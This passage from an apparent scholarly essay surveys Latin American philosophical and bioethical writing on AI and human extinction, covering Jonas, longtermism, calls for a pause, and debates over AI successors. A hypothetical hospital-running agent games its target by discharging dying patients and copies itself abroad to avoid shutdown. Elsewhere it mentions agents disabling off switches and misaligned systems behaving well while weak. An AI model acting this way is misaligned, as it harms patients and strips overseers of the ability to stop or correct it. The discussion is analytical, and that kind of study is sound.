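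This advice is sensible, but it departs somewhat from Jonas, who held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. Terrones worries about the essence of particular professions, such as medicine and teaching, and suggests that unemployment could put humanity's survival in question. Nobody could apply an absolute ban on gambling to every change in the labour market, so in practice he weighs harms against benefits. On enhancement, he wants strategies that bring the greatest possible benefit with the least impact, but Jonas meant his ban to exclude that kind of balancing.

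Rendall points out that anyone with enough imagination can tell a story in which a harmless policy ends in disaster. Cutting carbon emissions, for example, might cause a depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough, the rule would forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them. He would therefore restrict it to a few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war, where people understand the mechanism and have good reason to think one course more dangerous than the other.

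He also gives the rule a different justification. People who calculate case by case may take apocalyptic gambles too lightly, so a policy of ruling out such gambles should have better results. On this view, a longtermist could adopt Jonas's imperative as a practical rule.

AI probably meets Jonas's standard. The five-step argument describes a mechanism, and researchers have observed parts of it in small experiments, such as agents disabling an off switch. It is less clear whether AI meets Rendall's stricter standard, because people who accept the danger still disagree about whether stopping would be safer than going on.

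### A programme that joins the two

Moreta Reyes (2025), who teaches ethics at a technological institute in the Dominican Republic, wants philosophers to use Jonas and the longtermists together. In *La última frontera de la filosofía*, he calls a systematic philosophy of the long-term future the most urgent intellectual task of our time. He uses Jonas to explain why people must protect the future, Parfit to show how to reason about it, and Bostrom to turn that duty into a list of risks to reduce.

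He needs Parfit to answer the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses between a clean energy policy and a dirty one that will cause a climate catastrophe in 200 years. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after 200 years entirely different people would be alive under each policy. Those who suffer under the dirty policy cannot say that it made them worse off, because under the clean policy they would never have existed. Parfit's solution, as Moreta Reyes presents it, is to compare how good the outcomes are instead of asking who has been harmed.

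Jonas did not need this solution because he thought people have a duty to the idea of humanity, rather than to particular individuals, to ensure that people exist in the future and can live as human beings. The dirty policy violates that duty if it endangers genuine human life, whoever is born.

The two halves of the programme, longtermism and Jonas's ethics, also conflict over posthumans. Moreta Reyes argues that an ethics of the future must treat human nature as fluid, and he leaves open whether people should guide their own evolution. Jonas forbids gambling with the human essence. If people replaced themselves with trillions of happy digital minds, a longtermist might consider it the best thing that ever happened, while Jonas would consider it a violation of his imperative. Moreta Reyes does not say which view should take priority.

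He also attributes Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives to a population like today's surviving for another million years, which would produce only about 10<sup>14</sup> (see the third row of the table). The mistake doesn't affect his argument, which would lead to the same priorities with a hundredth as many people.

### The claims of the living

UMBAU mainly objects that longtermists' calculations let them ignore any present suffering that does not threaten humanity's potential. The objection is correct for the figures in the top row of the table, where $5,000 would save either one child from malaria or 50 trillion people through research. On those figures, no epidemic or famine could be bad enough to justify moving the money away from research, except through its effects on the distant future.

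Counting those effects can disadvantage people in poor countries. In a 2013 dissertation that UMBAU quotes, the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead concluded that it is "substantially more important" to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. A longtermist can reply that saving lives in poor countries costs much less, so donors should often still give there. This reasoning would help a child in Honduras, but it would still rank her life below a Swiss child's.

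Moreta Reyes reports two other replies from longtermists. The first is that many of their measures also help people now, as pandemic preparation does. The second is that even when a measure doesn't help the living, the stakes are so high that reducing existential risk takes priority. This second reply accepts what the critics object to. A longtermist could avoid the charge by recognising some duties to living people that no number of possible people can outweigh. Such a limit would leave the case for reducing AI risk largely intact, since the living are in danger too.

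Moreta Reyes also considers "cluelessness", the objection that nobody knows the very long-run effects of their actions. He answers that people should prefer strategies that look good across many possible futures, such as international cooperation. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the expected-value calculation, since a person who cannot estimate a change in probability cannot multiply by it. His answer is closer to Jonas's prudence than to Greaves and MacAskill's example.

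### Who may build it

The Spanish philosopher of science Antonio Diéguez thinks longtermism now serves the companies. He already had readers in the region, and Terrones had quoted his work on transhumanism in 2018. In *El apocalipsis*, an essay in the February 2026 issue of the magazine Letras Libres, Diéguez describes what he calls a favourite story of the technology magnates, in which an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy humanity but an aligned one would save it. In this story, regulation would prevent the builders from acting quickly and boldly enough, so they must be left free to act, because "solo ellos saben cómo hacerlo" (only they know how to do it). Longtermists make the matter seem urgent. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10, and Diéguez complains that longtermists would demand attention to the risk even if it were far lower.

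He does not quote a company leader who makes the whole argument, and the people he discusses want very different things. Yudkowsky wants to close the big AI laboratories. The investor Peter Thiel expects an Antichrist to exploit fear of technology and offer a world government that would control it, so he sees warnings about AI as a danger to the industry rather than a way to promote it.

The longtermist calculation does not support the magnates' conclusion either. It gives a reason to lower the risk, whoever does it. If competition between companies raised the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be 100 million lives, using Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. To justify their haste, the companies would still have to show that it makes a catastrophe less likely. Diéguez is right to distrust that claim, but a consistent longtermist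 should too.

He also suspects that the talk of apocalypse is marketing, but his evidence is thin. He asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the executives were sincere, and agreed with its answer that many may be truly frightened but the rhetoric also attracts capital.

Diéguez has a better objection to what some of these people want to save. He describes a 2025 gathering in a San Francisco mansion where engineers, investors and philosophers discussed what should come after humanity. One proposal was to build a superintelligence that could learn to be good, so that people would at least leave a moral heir. Diéguez asks why we should care whether whatever exists after our extinction shares our idea of goodness. Jonas's imperative to preserve genuine human life supports his objection, because a virtuous machine that outlived humanity would not be human life. Bostrom's definition of existential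 risk is less clearly opposed to the proposal, because it covers threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include such a machine.

Diéguez and Jonas treat forecasts differently. Diéguez gives predictions of doom the same very low value as the investor Marc Andreessen's optimism, because nobody knows the future. Jonas would agree that nobody knows, but would conclude that people should listen to the pessimist, at least if the danger is well grounded. In practice, both would restrain the companies building AI. Diéguez wants to reduce these companies' political power, which he thinks is easier and more urgent than containing AI itself, and he asks whether general AI is worth the energy it uses.

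### A pause

Henriques, who teaches at the Federal University of Alagoas in Brazil, uses Jonas to defend Yudkowsky's proposal, the most drastic in the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with tracking of all specialised chips, limits on the computing power anyone could use for training, and air strikes on data centres that broke the rules.

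Henriques says he is not competent to judge the technical argument, and instead compares the consequences of each side being right. If Yudkowsky is right and nobody pauses, everyone dies and future generations never exist. If the optimists are right and the world pauses anyway, it loses only some technological progress and some competition between companies. Henriques concludes that the mere possibility of destruction justifies a pause. He doubts that one will happen, because companies and countries are racing one another.

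A pause in AI development is reversible, unlike extinction, but people alive today could die because of it. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so that a ten-year pause would lead to 10 million deaths. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today should accept the pause if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. A longtermist who expects humanity to last a billion years would need a reduction of only about one-millionth of a percentage point, because ten years is about a hundred-millionth of that future. Jonas would not calculate a threshold, because he would not let people gamble with humanity's existence for an improvement such as better medicine.

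Jonas and the longtermists would therefore both support a pause that made humanity safer. But a pause might increase the risk if careful developers stopped and reckless ones continued. A longtermist would compare the probability of catastrophe with and without the pause and choose the lower. Jonas's rule can't decide between two courses that could both plausibly end in catastrophe, so he would also need at least a rough comparison of their likelihood. His rule counts heavily against part of Yudkowsky's plan, since bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war that Jonas feared in 1979. Henriques lists the air strikes without discussing this danger. A pause that governments negotiated and inspected would not have the same problem.

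Henriques, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Jonas would also disagree about when to resume AI development after a pause. Henriques wants to restrain development until there is enough evidence to rule out the bad prognoses, but no evidence can rule out a mere possibility, so his pause might never end. Yudkowsky sets a lower standard, confidence that the machine will not kill literally everyone, and he thinks reaching it could take about 30 years. Bostrom would also want the pause to end eventually, because he counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Jonas has no such reason to resume, and he could reject even a superintelligence that was certain to keep everyone alive if it would change what it means to be human.

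## Risk in Latin American bioethics: principles, injustice and dignity

Most Latin American bioethicists who write about AI focus on hospitals, patients and health ministries, and few discuss superintelligence. They draw on three traditions (principlism, social bioethics and Catholic personalism) that differ on what makes a technology dangerous.

### What counts as a risk

Most medical students learn principlism, the approach that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in a 1979 textbook. It holds that doctors and researchers should respect patients' autonomy, avoid harming them (non-maleficence), act for their benefit (beneficence) and share benefits and burdens fairly (justice). No principle automatically overrides the others, so people have to weigh them in each case. For a principlist, a risk is typically something that could happen to an identifiable group of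 patients, such as a wrong diagnosis or a treatment they did not knowingly accept.

Critics in Brazil objected that these principles were of little use to people who could not get into a clinic. Garrafa and Porto's intervention bioethics therefore starts from avoidable inequality. Garrafa distinguishes persistent problems, such as hunger and exclusion, from the emerging ones that new technologies create, and insists that the persistent ones are ethical problems too. He and Porto favour public policies that benefit the greatest number of people for the longest possible time.

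The bioethics of protection, which Fermin Roland Schramm in Rio de Janeiro and Miguel Kottow in Chile proposed in 2001, is a second form of social bioethics. Everyone is vulnerable, because anyone can fall ill or die, but some people are already suffering harm they cannot escape on their own. Schramm calls these people "vulnerados" and argues that the state has a special duty to protect them.

UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights gave the social approach international standing, partly because Latin American delegates argued for it. The declaration covers consent as well as access to health care, food and water. It also calls for due regard to the effects of the life sciences on future generations, which could support work on long-term risks.

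Catholic personalism, whose best-known textbook is by the Italian cardinal Elio Sgreccia, starts from human dignity. Personalists hold that people have dignity because of what they are, whatever their intelligence, health or usefulness, so nobody can lose it or have more of it than anyone else. They consider a technology dangerous if it leads people to treat a patient as a set of data or a faulty product, even if the patient's health improves.

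Some writers combine these traditions. In Paraguay, *Los desafíos bioéticos de la inteligencia artificial en medicina* (Silvero-Arévalos et al., 2026) uses the four principles to identify the problems of medical AI and personalism to judge them. Patients cannot give informed consent, for example, unless they know that an algorithm produced a recommendation, how often it is wrong and whether a human can review it. The article rejects both a technocratic view that judges AI only by its efficiency and an alarmist one that ignores its benefits. It cites Bostrom, but only on transhumanism. Its discussion of long-term implications covers genetic enhancement, embryo selection and precarious work, but not loss of control over AI.

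### A hopeful singularity

*Problemas bioéticos emergentes de la inteligencia artificial*, one of the earlier reviews, by the Colombian scholar Villalba Gómez (2016), discusses very advanced AI more fully. Citing Vinge and Kurzweil, he describes the technological singularity as a change from steady to exponential progress, and he expects human intelligence to benefit as people merge with their machines. He does not mention that Vinge's 1993 essay predicted that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence arrived. He also quotes a forecast that technology will either replace human capacities or increase them, but he explores only the second possibility.

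For the ethics of AI, Villalba Gómez relies mainly on a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, although he names only Bostrom. He takes from it a list of requirements for algorithms that do jobs people used to do. They should be transparent, predictable, hard to corrupt and open to inspection, and somebody should be responsible for their mistakes. The chapter later discusses superintelligence and the difficulty of giving a powerful machine good goals, but he leaves this out.

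He comes closest to discussing loss of control when he quotes the Mexican philosopher Jorge Linares on machines that end up dominating their users. Linares links this to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own logic. People who believe this may stop trying to direct technology and can become dependent on a machine that has no goals of its own.

As a remedy, Villalba Gómez recommends Garrafa's "four Ps":

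- prudence about the unknown;
- prevention of possible harm;
- precaution against the indiscriminate use of new technologies;
- protection of the excluded and the vulnerable.

These would be reasonable advice for anyone building a superintelligence, but he does not apply them to any particular system.

### Two articles from Brasília

In 2024 the *Revista Iberoamericana de Bioética*, a Spanish journal, published two articles on AI from the University of Brasília, the home of intervention bioethics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Injustice*, Cambraia and Pyrrho (2024) object to an "enchanted" ethics of algorithms. They argue that its followers assume all knowledge lies hidden in masses of data and that a superior intelligence will extract it, like an oracle. These followers also write as if AI would affect a universal human being and lead to the same dystopia for everyone.

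Cambraia and Pyrrho reply with cases in which the harm depended on a person's race, ethnicity or sex. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, missed dangerously low levels more often in black patients, because melanin absorbs light. Health insurers in the United States used algorithms that predicted patients' needs from the cost of their past care. Black and Latino patients had received less care for equally serious illnesses, so the algorithms underestimated how ill they were. Recruitment software continued to rank women lower after programmers set it to ignore sex.

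The designers of the insurers' algorithm wanted to find the sickest patients but used cost as a measurable stand-in for illness, a kind of failure alignment researchers would recognise. This evidence of injustice also supports the fourth premise of the risk argument, that it is hard to give a machine the goal people intend. Cambraia and Pyrrho come close to the argument again when they write that developers often do not control how their systems learn and decide. They find it reckless to let such systems, whose behaviour nobody can predict, influence people and interact with one another, as already happens in financial markets.

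They nevertheless dismiss general AI as speculation, because they think it would come close to human consciousness, which in their view depends on evolution, a body and life among other conscious beings. Like earlier objections about consciousness, this one does not address what an unconscious machine could do. They also write that existing AI cannot perform multiple tasks, but by 2024 chatbots already could.

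Their definition of general AI comes from a systematic review of AGI risks by Scott McLean and colleagues. The review covers the risk that a system will escape its owners' control, but Cambraia and Pyrrho do not discuss its findings. They do call for a pause to consider the danger of automating racist assumptions in medicine. They also describe much of the abstract debate about AI as a smokescreen that draws attention away from regulating the big technology companies, a version of the displacement objection.

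The other article, dos Santos's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Bioethics* (2024), gives large-scale danger more prominence. She applies intervention bioethics to AI and asks how AI will affect future generations. Her main source on the danger is *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They forecast AI that develops extremely fast, serves many purposes and acts with more autonomy than any earlier system. She follows them in writing that humanity faces its greatest bioethical dilemma ever.

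Her examples are deepfakes and killer drones, which she considers dangerous in the hands of fascists and others who love war. She attributes the danger to the people who own the machines, and does not cite Bostrom or ask why a machine might resist its owners. She expects the poor, who seldom benefit from technology, to be among the first to suffer if it goes wrong.

Dos Santos is also suspicious of fear. She borrows the phrase "medo globalizado" (globalised fear) from Schramm and argues that such fear makes people neglect problems that need thought and block changes that would help them. Governments could also use fear of AI as an excuse to control their citizens. Jonas wanted people to cultivate fear on behalf of distant generations, but he paid less attention to who might exploit it. Dos Santos wants education and "bioethical mechanisms of control", and she criticises Brazil's legislators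 for introducing a bill to regulate AI only recently.

### Algor-ethics

*Algor-ética y una mirada bioética a la inteligencia artificial* (Gamboa-Bernal, 2024) is an editorial in *Persona y Bioética*, a personalist journal at the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia. The word "algor-ética" comes from Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Benanti wants designers to translate ethical guidelines into instructions a machine can carry out, as a defence against "algor-cracia", or rule by algorithms. Gamboa-Bernal proposes ten guidelines, starting with respect for human dignity, and describes AI as above all a tool whose benefits and harms depend on how people use it.

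The fifth guideline is "seguridad", by which Gamboa-Bernal mainly means protecting human beings, as distinct from cybersecurity. He suggests refining the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules for robots, the first of which forbids them to harm people. He draws here on a Mexican book chapter about the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in California. He does not mention the principle that calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI. He refers to a danger to the human species only when discussing family, cultural and economic models that AI might help to spread.

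His most useful proposal is that machines should have something like a feeling of uncertainty, so that a machine that did not know how to protect a human value, above all life, would have to ask a person for help. Russell has made a similar proposal in AI safety, and an example shows why it might work. Suppose a hospital system estimates a 60 percent chance that a patient wants an operation. Operating is worth 10 if she wants it and −10 if she does not. Operating without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she can refuse an operation she doesn't want.

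The advantage of asking shrinks as the system becomes more confident. At 99 percent, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so even a slight delay could make asking seem pointless. A system that was confident about the wrong goal would have no reason to ask, so uncertainty makes a system safer only if it is uncertain about the right things.

### The Vatican on existential risk

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, uses the term "existential risk" in a passage on war, so Catholic bioethicists can take the term from a Church document rather than from Bostrom. The note says it is a small step from machines that kill precisely without human control to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some researchers fear that these could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and the note says this danger "demands serious attention". The note's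 next paragraph calls the misuse of AI by malicious people a more immediate and pressing concern.

The note uses the term "existential" more loosely than Bostrom, who would not apply it to the loss of a region. It attributes the danger to weapons rather than to a machine's goals.

The Vatican discusses AGI separately, as a temptation to idolatry. People who looked to a superior machine for meaning would be worshipping something they had made, and humanity would be "enslaved to its own work". In the same passage, the Vatican observes that people are increasingly giving machines control of the world's resources. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, but the Vatican then turns to religion without pursuing the point.

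Pope Leo XIV returned to AI in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. The United States bishops' conference's report on the launch, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), shows the pope greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and quotes Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the Argentine who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, on the need not to lose sight of human dignity. These reports emphasise concerns of personalism and social justice more than the danger of a machine escaping control.

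There is little sign that the region's bioethicists took up the 2025 passage on existential risk. The Colombian editorial and the articles from Brasília came out before it. In October 2025 a Salesian university in Ecuador published a collection of essays. Its coordinator, Bolaños Vivas, introduces the collection chapter by chapter in *Bioética*. When he describes the chapters on AI, he mentions risks such as biased data, invasion of privacy and transhumanist threats to dignity, but not human extinction.

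Silvero-Arévalos and his colleagues discuss neither Vatican text, although they published in the journal of a Catholic university in Chiclayo, the Peruvian city where Leo had been bishop. They could hardly have used the encyclical, which appeared six days after they revised the article, but the 2025 note was already more than a year old. Two publications are limited evidence, and other bioethicists may have responded elsewhere.

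### An imported triage system

Suppose a public hospital buys a foreign AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Each year the hospital receives 1,000 seriously ill patients, half with light skin and half with dark skin. The system relies partly on pulse oximeters.

| Seriously ill patients wrongly told to wait | Light skin | Dark skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
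| Nurses alone | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Imported system | 15 | 45 | 60 |

For a principlist, the principles conflict here. Beneficence favours the system, because it makes 20 fewer dangerous mistakes. Justice counts against it, because light-skinned patients get all the benefit and five more dark-skinned patients have to wait. Respect for autonomy requires the hospital to tell patients about the system and let them ask for a nurse's opinion, although someone struggling to breathe can hardly give informed consent. The principles identify these concerns but do not determine how much unfairness is acceptable to avoid 20 dangerous mistakes.

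A supporter of the bioethics of protection would start with the 45 patients. If they cannot afford a private hospital, they depend on the state to protect them, so the hospital should correct the readings or keep the nurses' assessment for them. An intervention bioethicist would also ask why the hospital has too few doctors, whether the licence fee would save more people if it paid for staff, and who will own the patients' data. A committee that only compared error rates would miss these questions, which are often the most important ones about such a purchase.

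A personalist would object if staff began treating patients as scores. Silvero-Arévalos and his colleagues require supervision to be effective rather than just formal, so a nurse must have the time and authority to overrule the system. But equal dignity does not determine who should get the last bed when two patients need it, so a personalist still needs another rule.

### A system that escapes control

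Now suppose the supplier offers an AI agent to run all the country's public hospitals. The agent buys medicines, assigns staff and writes its own software, and its goal is to reduce recorded deaths. It starts discharging dying patients so that they die at home and the hospitals do not record their deaths. It also copies itself to computers outside the country, because a shutdown would interfere with its goal.

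Principlists could easily explain why this is wrong, but their usual safeguards would do less to prevent it. Before approving a clinical trial, a committee compares the risks and benefits for a defined group, obtains their consent and arranges to stop the trial if early results show harm. An escaped agent would endanger people outside any such group, who had not consented. A rule for stopping early also works only if the harm is visible while people can still intervene. Under Shulman's inequality, a misaligned agent might behave well while it was weak, and so pass every review.

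Social bioethicists could show that patients without access to a private hospital would suffer first, and would want the foreign supplier held responsible for the harm. Garrafa's precaution would also justify delaying the purchase without proof that the agent was dangerous. But the bioethics of protection gives the state the duty to protect people, and a health ministry could not do so if it could not switch the agent off. Analysing power also involves identifying who benefits, and there might be no beneficiary once the agent was out of control.

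Personalists have the clearest objection to the version of the story where the agent runs the hospitals well. They can object that people would have given up decisions about one another's lives to something that cannot take responsibility for them. The Vatican holds that only a human person can be morally responsible, but the agent could be dangerous without being responsible for anything. A personalist who thinks of AI as a tool may overlook this danger, because a tool normally serves whoever is using it.

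None of the three traditions offers a technical method for making the agent accept correction. But an ethics committee can refuse to approve a ventilator that nurses cannot turn off, even though bioethicists do not design ventilators. It could likewise require evidence that an AI system will let people stop and change it, even when that interferes with the system's goal.

### Why catastrophe stays marginal

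One reason is that bioethicists usually begin with patients, and a catastrophe that threatened everyone would not fall within any one clinic or medical specialty. When dos Santos searched a health database in January 2024 for recent Portuguese articles on bioethics, AI and human rights, she found only three, all about AI in health care. A health database was bound to favour such articles, but it is also where a bioethicist would normally look.

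The priority of present injustice is a more principled reason. A bioethicist in Brasília who sees patients going without treatment may reasonably decide to work on that first. But neither form of social bioethics requires anyone to ignore catastrophe. Garrafa and Porto judge policies by whether they benefit the greatest number of people for the longest possible time, and a policy that prevented human extinction would do that. Schramm's special duty to people already suffering harm also leaves room to protect those who are only vulnerable, as public health services do when they vaccinate healthy children.

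Villalba Gómez, Cambraia and Pyrrho, dos Santos and Gamboa-Bernal all cited texts that could have led them to the argument about losing control of AI, but they used these texts for other purposes. Unfamiliarity with the sources therefore explains less than one might expect about why they didn't take up the argument. They may not have read every source closely, but their existing interests in responsibility, justice and human dignity probably influenced what they took from these texts.

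A further obstacle is the belief that AI is above all a tool, because it leaves no separate problem of control to study.

### Potter and the science of survival

Human extinction falls within bioethics as one of its founders, the American biochemist and cancer researcher Van Rensselaer Potter, conceived it. In a 1970 article, he introduced the word "bioethics" to a wide readership and called it "the science of survival". He feared that knowledge was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. His main concerns were overpopulation, pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources, and he wanted biologists and humanists to work together to keep humanity alive.

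Scholars at Georgetown University in Washington soon gave "bioethics" its narrower medical meaning, and principlism developed there. Potter responded in *Global Bioethics* (1988) by trying to reunite medical ethics with concern for the environment. He distinguished acceptable survival from merely biological or miserable survival. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he counts a permanently dismal future as an existential catastrophe.

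Latin America's social bioethicists have reason to welcome Potter, since they too rejected the narrow medical meaning of bioethics. Cambraia and Pyrrho write that bioethics arose when scientific progress seemed dizzying and threatening, and that its broader form considers the present and future effects of technology on society and the environment. An AI catastrophe would be one of those effects. Few bioethicists in the region have drawn this conclusion, although Vilaça, for one, has written directly about human extinction.

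Potter's example shows that survival is a legitimate subject for bioethics, but it does not support any particular forecast about AI. He also meant his remedy, greater human wisdom, for dangers such as pollution, which do not resist attempts to correct them.

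## Human extinction as a question for bioethics

Murilo Vilaça probably comes closer than any other Latin American bioethicist to treating human extinction as a subject in its own right. He works at the National School of Public Health in Rio de Janeiro, part of the public health foundation Fiocruz. With the Italian philosopher Andrea Lavazza, he asked what people should leave behind if they could no longer prevent their extinction. With Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, he asked whether people worry disproportionately about superintelligence. In 2026 he published a sharp reply to Émile Torres, who had asked how bad it would be if a superintelligence killed everyone. All three texts are in English and appeared in foreign journals, and the reply has an abstract in French but not in Portuguese.

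### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres works on existential ethics, the study of whether human extinction would be bad or wrong, and why. Torres's 2025 article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, *If artificial superintelligence were to cause our extinction, would that be so bad?*, applies this work to AI. It relies on a distinction between the process of going extinct and the subsequent state of being extinct. For example, two people might agree that a pandemic that killed everyone would be terrible, but one might object only to the suffering and the eight billion deaths, while the other also minds that nobody would ever live afterwards.

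Torres divides existential ethics into three main positions:

- On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Being extinct harms nobody, because nobody is left to harm.
- On further-loss views, being extinct is bad as well, because it prevents all future lives and achievements. Parfit and the longtermists think this.
- On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than carrying on. Some people hold such a view because they think life contains too much suffering, and others because they want superior beings to replace us.

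Torres then asks readers to imagine a superintelligence that causes human extinction, and concludes that nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, would consider the murder of everyone on Earth extremely bad. A person can think the world would be better without people and still object to killing them. The three positions lead to different judgments when nobody is killed, as the last two rows of this table show.

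| Case | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist who wants AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | Extremely bad, because of the deaths | Even worse, because the future is lost too | Extremely bad |
| Everyone freely stops having children, and nothing replaces them | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Bad | Bad |
| Everyone freely stops having children, and flourishing AI systems take over | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Depends on whether the systems carry on what mattered | Good |

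Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, names the two kinds of extinction in the last two rows. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people in the technology industry who say they oppose human extinction oppose only the final kind, because they count posthumans as human. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also permits this position.

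*Cuatro conceptos clave en la ética existencial del cuidado de la salud* (Torres, 2025) presents these ideas in Spanish in an American medical ethics journal. Spanish neatly expresses the main distinction, between going extinct and being extinct, as "extinguirse" and "estar extinto". Torres also explains that "existencial" here means related to existence and does not refer to existentialism, a useful clarification in a region where many philosophers grew up reading Sartre. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 "billones" of people might live over the next ten million years, which English speakers could misread as 500 billion but which means 500 trillion.

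According to the same article, Western thinkers ignored the ethics of extinction until recently because, before the nineteenth century, almost none of them believed extinction could happen. Many thought that God had made a complete chain of beings that could not lose a link, and Christians expected the end of the world to lead to eternal life. Torres explicitly limits this explanation to the West, so it does not cover the Amazonian stories that Danowski and Viveiros de Castro collected, in which whole humanities come to an end.

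### Heirs made of silicon

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, begin with an emergency. Climate change or a series of incurable viruses is slowly making the Earth uninhabitable, and people can no longer save themselves. Their argument for building artificial successors runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings collectively have intrinsic value, because they are conscious and rational.
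2. If there is nothing else of value in the universe, their extinction might leave it with none.
3. Robots that closely imitated people could preserve part of that value, even if the robots were not conscious.
4. Preserving part of it is better than preserving nothing, so people who face certain extinction have a reason to build such robots.

They take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to replace her dying daughter. Each robot would observe a particular person, learn their voice, posture, knowledge, tastes and affections, and receive their memories as stories, images and sounds. The robots would not contain scanned brains.

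The third premise is the hardest to defend, because many philosophers think only conscious beings have intrinsic value, and Lavazza and Vilaça accept that their robots would probably not be conscious. They reply that the robots could still behave morally, for example by accepting damage to help someone else. The robots might also restart life from simple chemicals and speed up its evolution towards beings like us.

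Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that the first reply is enough, because few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if they became brilliant at chess or the piano. The second reply avoids this difficulty because conscious beings would eventually exist. But then the value lies in those beings, and an automated laboratory designed to restart life might do just as well as robots that imitated particular people.

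Lavazza and Vilaça also consider extinction caused by a superintelligence. They suggest that a network of successors, if enough of them were ready, might defeat it. If they failed, the superintelligence might count as a "super-successor", since human beings had created and educated it. Erler answers both points well. Successors able to defeat a rogue superintelligence would have to be powerful and safe, so somebody would already have solved the alignment problem, and the successors could then protect living people too. On the second point, Erler notes that the usual worry is about an unconscious system that pursues a badly chosen goal by terrible means. The orthogonality thesis supports this reply, since it implies that a machine could know everything people had done without caring about any of it.

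Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) compare the successors to an insurance policy in their reply to Erler, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*. They want people to try to prevent extinction and to build successors in case the attempt fails. They do not want to hasten extinction on the ground that humans are imperfect. They also dislike the word "rogue", which suggests a conscious and dishonest machine, and would rather speak of an AI that no longer serves human interests. That phrase describes Bostrom's worry well, and it does not refute Erler's point about alignment. They accept that the successors would have to be safe but do not explain how to make them so.

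Somebody would also have to choose the robots' characteristics and decide which people they should imitate, because nobody could build billions of them. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, or artists with rich emotional lives, and whether to exclude criminals. They expect people to disagree hopelessly, so they propose that a machine learning system choose. People could vote to delegate the decision to it.

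Lavazza and Vilaça hope that the best experts, supervised by the whole world, could make this "ultimate algorithm" as neutral as possible. But its designers would first have to give it an objective, which would largely determine whom it selected. Corrêa's voting example shows this difficulty on a small scale, since the same rankings produced different winners under different rules. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that similar algorithms could guide choices today, such as those about climate change, and might help people avoid extinction. People who relied on them would have to guard against the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

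### Vilaça's case against Torres

Torres cited *Human Extinction and AI* in a footnote as an example of something they object to. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) defends the article, which he wrote with Lavazza, and also attacks the way Torres argues in general.

Vilaça first complains that Torres hardly reviews the literature. Torres had written that bioethicists have not adequately examined extinction by superintelligence and that philosophers lack a robust framework for discussing it. Vilaça replies that whoever makes such claims has to prove them. He searched Google Scholar for works from 2000 to 2024 that contain both "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework", and got 259 results, or 174 when he added "ethics". He admits that some may be irrelevant. "Theoretical framework" is a stock phrase in academic writing, so the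 count is a poor measure of how many of these works discuss whether extinction would be bad.

Vilaça could have cited better evidence. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns lists several philosophers, including herself, who have asked whether extinction would be bad or wrong and why, in works going back to 2014. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) argues that the welfare of future lives is a better reason to prevent extinction than any additional value humanity may have. Vilaça mentions neither work, and the only overlooked work on superintelligence he names is his own article with Agar.

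Vilaça's complaint weakens Torres's claim to be filling a gap, but not the conclusion about mass murder. A longer bibliography might add reasons why extinction is bad, but it is hard to see how it could make killing everyone acceptable. Vilaça also suspects Torres of begging the question, that is, of assuming the conclusion in order to prove it. Torres's statements about the literature may be unsupported, but the conclusion about murder does not depend on them.

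Vilaça also finds it unclear why these three positions are the main ones. Torres could reasonably answer that being extinct must be worse than continuing to exist, better, or neither, and that each position corresponds to one of these possibilities. Vilaça objects more convincingly to sentences that begin with what "transhumanists" would say, since Torres supports them with only two texts by Bostrom.

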